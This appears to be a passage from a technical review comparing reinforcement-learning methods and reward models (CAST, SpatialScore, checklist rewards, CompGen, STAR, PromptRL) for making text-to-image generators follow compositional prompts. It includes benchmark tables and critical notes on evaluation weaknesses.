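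The generator makes 16 images for each prompt. Qwen3-VL-8B answers the questions, and the score s_k for atom k is the probability it gives to the correct answer, as in GenEval 2. CAST then calculates a separate advantage for each atom:

A_k = (s_k − group mean of s_k) / group standard deviation of s_k

In a group with equal numbers of the two cow pictures, the first kind gets +1 for the count and −1 for the position, and the second kind gets the reverse. Simply adding these up would cancel them out, so CAST applies them to different parts of the picture. The vision-language model receives the image and processes the prompt as though it were writing it. Its attention weights, which measure how strongly each word draws on each part of the image, give a map w_k for every atom. The training signal at position p in the image is

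M_p = A_1 · w_1,p + A_2 · w_2,p + … + A_K · w_K,p

Training makes the generator's choices at p more likely where M_p is positive and less likely where it is negative.

CAST also limits the generator's exploration to two consecutive early steps, whereas Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise at every step. To choose these steps, Yu and Lu predicted the finished image at each step and measured how well it matched the prompt. The match improved quickly, then levelled off after about 21% of the steps for FLUX.2-dev and 14% for Qwen-Image-2512, a later version of Qwen-Image. By then, the main layout was visible.

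All the reinforcement learning runs used the same 128 compositional prompts, 2,048 generated images and 128 updates, to isolate the effect of the reward and how training applies it. One comparison run used an aesthetic score as the reward, and another averaged the atom scores into a single reward. A third baseline fine-tuned each generator on the best 3 of 64 images per prompt, without reinforcement learning. The table shows GenEval 2 scores.

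| Method | FLUX.2-dev, overall | Count | Position | Qwen-Image-2512, overall | Count | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 83.2 | 66.2 | 73.3 | 78.0 | 67.1 | 59.6 |
| Best 3 of 64 images | 83.9 | 67.3 | 74.2 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| Aesthetic reward | 81.9 | 64.2 | 72.7 | 77.9 | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| Average of atom scores | 84.5 | 68.4 | 75.0 | 79.6 | 70.5 | 58.6 |
| CAST | 86.0 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 72.4 | 60.5 |

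Yu and Lu call the aesthetic score a preference reward, but it comes from the LAION aesthetic predictor, which scores an image without using the prompt. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence about PickScore or HPSv3.

CAST raised both generators' scores by 2.8 points, about twice the gain from the averaged reward. The overall scores are too high to be geometric means, so they are best read as the share of atoms that are correct. If atoms were independent, FLUX.2-dev's gain would raise the share of fully correct prompts from about 33% to 40%. Qwen-Image-2512 gained less than a point on position, so CAST doesn't help every skill equally.

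Yu and Lu emphasise a larger advantage, up to 3.07 times the gain from the averaged reward, on a subset of 50 hard prompts. They selected these from the prompts on which the untuned FLUX.2-dev's scores varied most between attempts. Such prompts give reinforcement learning the most signal to learn from, so the full set is a better guide to the usual benefit.

In an ablation on FLUX.2-dev, replacing the averaged reward with separate advantages, without maps, raised the score from 84.5 to 85.1. Adding the maps raised it to 86.0. Shuffling the maps between atoms reduced it to 85.0, so the maps' benefit depends on sending each advantage to the right region. All versions used the same early exploration period, so its contribution is unknown. The error bars, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points, cover variation across generated images but not across training runs.

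On FLUX.2-dev, CAST took 32.9 GPU-hours, barely more than the 32.4 for the averaged reward, while fine-tuning on the best 3 of 64 images took 750 GPU-hours. The main weakness of the experiment is that GenEval 2 and the training reward use the same judge and the same kind of question, and the training prompts resemble the benchmark's. Some of the gain may therefore reflect what the judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, recognises easily.

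### A reward model for position

GenEval's position check can't evaluate a prompt with five spatial relations. In *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, SpatialScore, to judge how well images match such prompts.

GPT-5 wrote prompts with several spatial relations, such as a stovetop with a frying pan on the left burner and a kettle on the right. It then changed one or more relations, for instance by swapping the pan and the kettle. One of three generators, picked at random, made an image from each version. The image from the original prompt is the winner for that prompt, and the image from the changed prompt is the loser. People discarded pairs in which the winner was wrong or both images had the same layout, leaving about 80,000 pairs.

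These pairs address the same problem as CrossPairs, which gives one image a right and a wrong caption. Here the images differ, so the effect of their appearance doesn't cancel exactly. But since the same generator made both, the winner shouldn't usually be the prettier one. Reinforcement learning also uses a reward to compare images made for the same prompt, so the pairs match how the reward will be used.

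Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the pairs to produce SpatialScore, which chose the correct image in 95.8% of 365 new pairs. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2.1 scored between 46% and 51%, no better than guessing. HPSv3 reached 65.2%, GPT-5 89.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 95.1%. SpatialScore's lead over Gemini is only about three pairs, and the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs. Fine-tuning still improved accuracy a great deal, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 60.2% before it.

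They then tuned FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO's method, using SpatialScore as the reward, and compared it with a version tuned on GenEval's check. The comparison used two benchmarks, TIIF-Bench and UniGenBench++, which both have short and long versions of their prompts. GPT-4o judged the TIIF-Bench images and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the UniGenBench++ images, so the scores don't come from SpatialScore.

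| Test, in per cent | Untuned | Tuned on GenEval's check | Tuned on SpatialScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIIF-Bench relations, short prompts | 76.9 | 85.1 | 87.5 |
| TIIF-Bench relations, long prompts | 75.8 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| UniGenBench++ 2D layout, short prompts | 76.6 | 72.6 | 87.5 |
| UniGenBench++ 2D layout, long prompts | 81.9 | 44.5 | 89.1 |
| UniGenBench++ 3D layout, long prompts | 74.2 | 40.5 | 80.1 |

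The version tuned on GenEval's check improved on short prompts about relations but lost much of its ability to follow long prompts. In the sample images, it left out whole objects, such as candles and a tent. Multiplying its GenEval accuracies together would have predicted an improvement on longer prompts, so that kind of estimate can be badly wrong. This is only one model, and a shorter run or a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model might have done less damage.

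Tuning with SpatialScore also improved skills it wasn't mainly designed for. On GenEval, counting rose from 0.70 to 0.88 and attribute binding from 0.45 to 0.66, while position rose from 0.19 to 0.37. The reward model's instructions also mention object attributes, which may explain part of the gain in binding. On the stronger Qwen-Image, tuning with SpatialScore raised the 3D layout score on short prompts from 85.2% to 91.7%.

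### Checklists and learned rules

SpatialScore needs a large set of human-checked pairs for what is mainly one skill. A checklist can cover whatever a prompt specifies and doesn't require training a new reward model. For the reward that accompanies Arena-T2I Hard, Ban and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro split each prompt into yes-no questions and record which ones depend on others. "A red cat sitting on a blue chair" gives five questions, about the cat, its colour, the chair, the chair's colour and whether the cat is sitting on it. If the image shows a red cat but no chair, the last two questions count as failed without the judge answering them, and the image scores 2 out of 5. Without this rule, the judge might answer yes to "Is the chair blue?" when the image shows a blue sofa.

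In one study, researchers trained on about 10,000 randomly chosen user prompts, with an average of 18 questions each, and used PickScore as a second reward to preserve the look of the images. They calculated advantages separately for each reward before adding them, because the reward with the larger spread would otherwise dominate.

On FLUX.1-dev, training with the checklist reward alone raised the share of satisfied questions on held-out prompts by 6.8% of its starting value and lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training with both the checklist and PickScore as rewards raised the share by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Surprisingly, adding PickScore helped the generator follow prompts, possibly because clearer pictures are easier for the judge to verify.

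The next table shows the percentage of questions satisfied on Arena-T2I Hard, where a different judge from the one used in training answered them.

| Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 32.8 | 44.6 |
| HPSv3 | 28.1 | 46.8 |
| PickScore | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Four general rewards together | 32.2 | 46.1 |
| Checklist and PickScore | 40.5 | 52.9 |

The combination is clearly the best, but tuning closed only about a fifth of the gap between FLUX.1-dev and the strongest commercial generator, which scores 85.5%. Each prompt has roughly 30 questions, so a generator that satisfies 53% of them will almost never get a whole prompt right.

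The dependency rule helped. A vision-language model compared images from different versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Against the full version, a version trained without the rule won 45.8% of comparisons, and a version trained with a fixed list of 15 general questions won 46.6%. Human voters preferred the full version to the untuned generator in 55.9% of pairs, a modest lead, though they judged the whole image and not just its content.

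A fixed list works better if it is learned from people's choices. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) learned one from only 256 preference pairs. Gemini 3 Flash explained why people had preferred one image in each pair and turned the explanations into general rules. A regression then weighted each rule by how well it predicted the choices and dropped the rules that added nothing. The process repeated with new rules drawn from pairs that the list still got wrong. The final reward is a weighted sum of a vision-language model's probabilities of "yes" for each rule.

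Qwen3-VL-8B, judging by rules learned from HPSv3's pairs, predicted 62.5% of people's choices on MMRB2, a separate benchmark, while HPSv3 itself predicted 59.4%. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on these rules raised its overall score on TIIF-Bench's short prompts from 65.3% to 71.6%, while tuning on HPSv3 raised it to 68.8%.

Text rendering rose from 45.7% to 65.2% and attributes from 78.0% to 84.5%, but relations fell from 76.6% to 76.2%, and from 73.5% to 69.8% on long prompts. Rules learned from PickScore's data changed the relation scores by less than a point. Results were better on UniGenBench++, where layout scores rose by 1.5 to 3.8 points. The weak results on relations may come from the training data, since the regression keeps a rule only if it helps predict people's choices. Kao and colleagues have made the general reward easier to inspect, but a rule about position would still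 get little weight if annotators often overlooked wrong positions.

### When every image fails

Longer training prompts create a difficulty of their own. Suppose that an image gets a reward of 1 only if every atom is right, and that the generator gets each of ten atoms right 68% of the time. If the atoms are independent, it satisfies the whole prompt in 0.68^10, or about 2%, of its attempts. The chance that a group of 16 images contains at least one success is then

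1 − (1 − 0.02)^16 ≈ 0.28

The other 72% of groups contain only failures, and the generator learns nothing from them, although their images take just as much compute to make. A group of 24 would contain a success 38% of the time, and raising that to 90% would take a group of 114.

Even the useful groups give a crude signal, because all the failed images in a group get the same advantage. When one image in a group of 16 succeeds, it gets an advantage of +3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26, whether it has nine atoms right or none.

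Partial credit solves most of this problem. In the same example, the images would have 6.8 correct atoms on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, so scores would differ within nearly every group, giving the generator something to learn from. But a generator can raise its average score by improving easy atoms, such as colours, while the counts stay wrong. CAST's separate advantages counteract this. If a count is right in only one image of 16, that image gets an advantage of about +3.9 for the count, however many easy atoms the prompt contains.

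Another response is to start with easy prompts. CompGen, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, does this with prompts of controlled difficulty. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation*, define the difficulty of a scene graph as

objects × max(1, attributes / objects) × max(1, relations / objects)

The supplement to *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* gives the example of a white rabbit eating a fresh carrot under a tree heavy with apples. Its graph has four objects, two attributes and three relations, so the difficulty is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. With eight attributes it would be 8, but with none it would still be 4, so the measure is rather coarse. One of the example's questions also mistakenly asks whether the apple is fresh, when the prompt describes the carrot as fresh, so a generator rewarded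 on that question would learn the wrong attribute binding.

CompGen makes each prompt by randomly adding and removing parts of a graph until the graph's difficulty falls in the desired range. A language model then turns the graph into a sentence. The training set has 10,000 prompts, spread evenly over difficulties from 1 to 10. For each image, the vision-language model LLaVA answers questions about the objects, counts, attributes and relations. The reward is LLaVA's average probability of answering "yes", which already gives partial credit.

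Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts in different orders. With prompts in random order, the model's GenEval score rose from about 42% to a peak of 52.1%. With a gradual shift from easy to hard prompts, the peak was 54.6%. About 10 of the 12.6 points therefore came without any curriculum. The other 2.5 points aren't far above the variation expected between two GenEval scores, and each schedule seems to have been run only once. Wang and colleagues warn in the supplement that introducing hard prompts too early can make rewards sparse, but partial credit had already removed much of that problem, which may be why the order mattered so little.

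Training on mostly easy or mostly hard prompts gave worse results than the even mix. Splitting the reward into questions had a larger effect than the order of the prompts. When LLaVA answered one question about the whole prompt, the GenEval score was 44.0%, compared with 53.9% in the main experiment, which used separate questions.

### Using the generator's own attention

CAST needs a vision-language model to locate each atom, but a generator's own attention weights also link words to parts of the picture. *STAR* (Shen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses these weights to strengthen the update in the regions most closely linked to the prompt. It keeps the same reward and advantage, but at each denoising step it multiplies the advantage by a factor that is largest in those regions and smallest in the background.

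This change to Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.95 to 0.976 and attribute binding from 0.86 to 0.94, while increasing training time by less than 2%. Text accuracy reached 0.976, compared with 0.92 in the original Flow-GRPO experiment.

STAR's training signal doesn't identify which atom is wrong. If the cows are right and the bench is wrong, both regions get an advantage with the same sign. In CAST's ablation, a similar variant with one advantage per image and a combined attention map gained 0.4 points over the averaged reward, while the full method gained 1.4.

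STAR's GenEval score of 0.976, like Flow-GRPO's 0.95, must partly reflect a style that suits the judge. Shen and colleagues measured STAR only on the three tasks it was tuned for and show only sample images for other prompts, so its effect on longer prompts is unknown.

### The generator or the rewriter?

A language model can also learn to rewrite prompts through reinforcement learning, as in RePrompt. *PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that RePrompt raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.76. RePrompt changes only the prompts, so the gain disappears when FLUX.1-dev is used without the rewriter.

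PromptRL trains the image generator and a prompt rewriter together, partly because tuned generators can become sensitive to how prompts are worded. Wang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the test prompts and compared the scores.

| Model | GenEval, original wording | GenEval, paraphrased | Text accuracy, original wording | Text accuracy, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
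| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Paraphrasing the prompts cut Flow-GRPO's lead over the untuned generator on GenEval from 34 points to 18, so about half of the gain depended on the wording used in tuning. The paraphrases can't have been much worse as descriptions, because the untuned generator scored higher with them. On text rendering, about 80% of the lead remained, perhaps because the tuning prompts for that task were more varied.

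Wang and colleagues describe this as memorising surface features of the prompts instead of learning the visual concepts. That slightly overstates the problem, because an 18-point lead on new wording is still substantial. But the drop does show that testing new objects in the old template can miss an important limit on transfer.

PromptRL generates some images in each group from the original prompt and the rest from rewritten versions, and scores them all with the same reward. It updates the generator using every image, but the rewriter using only the images from rewritten prompts. A rewrite that scores worse than the original prompt tends to get a negative advantage, which makes it less likely.

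Prompt rewriting also makes the images in a group differ more. In one example set, images that FLUX.1-dev made from the same prompt had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.93, while Stable Diffusion 1.5's ranged from 0.58 to 0.72. Rewriting lowered FLUX.1-dev's similarity to about 0.85, which leaves larger differences between images for the reward to score.

PromptRL reaches 0.97 on GenEval and 0.98 on text accuracy, and needs less than half as many training images as tuning the generator alone. Both scores are for the tuned generator and trained rewriter together, so measuring each one's contribution would require testing the tuned and untuned generators with and without the rewriter. RePrompt scores 0.76 on GenEval with the same generator, which suggests that tuning the generator contributed a good deal to PromptRL's score, though the two rewriters also differ. Keeping the original prompts in PromptRL's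 training groups should make the generator less dependent on rewriting.

### Transfer beyond the target benchmark

Tests that the remedies weren't tuned towards give a fairer comparison. DPG-Bench is useful because its 1,065 prompts are detailed, at about 70 words each. Qwen-Image-Bench measures overall quality as well as fit to the prompt. All scores are out of 100.

| Tuned with | Generator | Outside test | Before | After |
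|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval's check | FLUX.1-dev | DPG-Bench | 82.9 | 57.0 |
| SpatialScore | FLUX.1-dev | DPG-Bench | 82.9 | 85.0 |
| SpatialScore | FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 65 | 78 |
| Checklist and PickScore | FLUX.1-dev | DPG-Bench | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| Checklist and PickScore | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | DPG-Bench | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, PickScore data | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | UniGenBench++, long prompts | 64.0 | 67.7 |
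| CompGen | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DPG-Bench | 62.2 | 78.7 |
| CompGen | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GenEval | 42.1 | 53.9 |
| CAST | FLUX.2-dev | Qwen-Image-Bench | 52.8 | 53.4 |

The sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable. FLUX.1-dev has two different starting scores on DPG-Bench, presumably because the teams scored it differently. CompGen's large gains come from a generator released in 2022, which had far more room to improve. CAST's small gain on Qwen-Image-Bench mainly shows that the method didn't reduce general quality.

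SpatialScore, the checklist and CompGen all used training prompts with freer wording than GenEval's templates, and all three improved on long prompts from another source. The only large loss came from training on short templates. AutoRubric-T2I also improved on long prompts, although its score on relations rose less than its overall score.

This pattern suggests that the training prompts matter as much as the reward, but the comparison on FLUX.1-dev changed both at once. Training with SpatialScore used long prompts full of relations, while training with GenEval's check used short templates. Tuning the same generator on SpatialScore with only short templates would help separate the two effects. If it still followed long prompts well, that would suggest the reward was the main factor preventing the loss.
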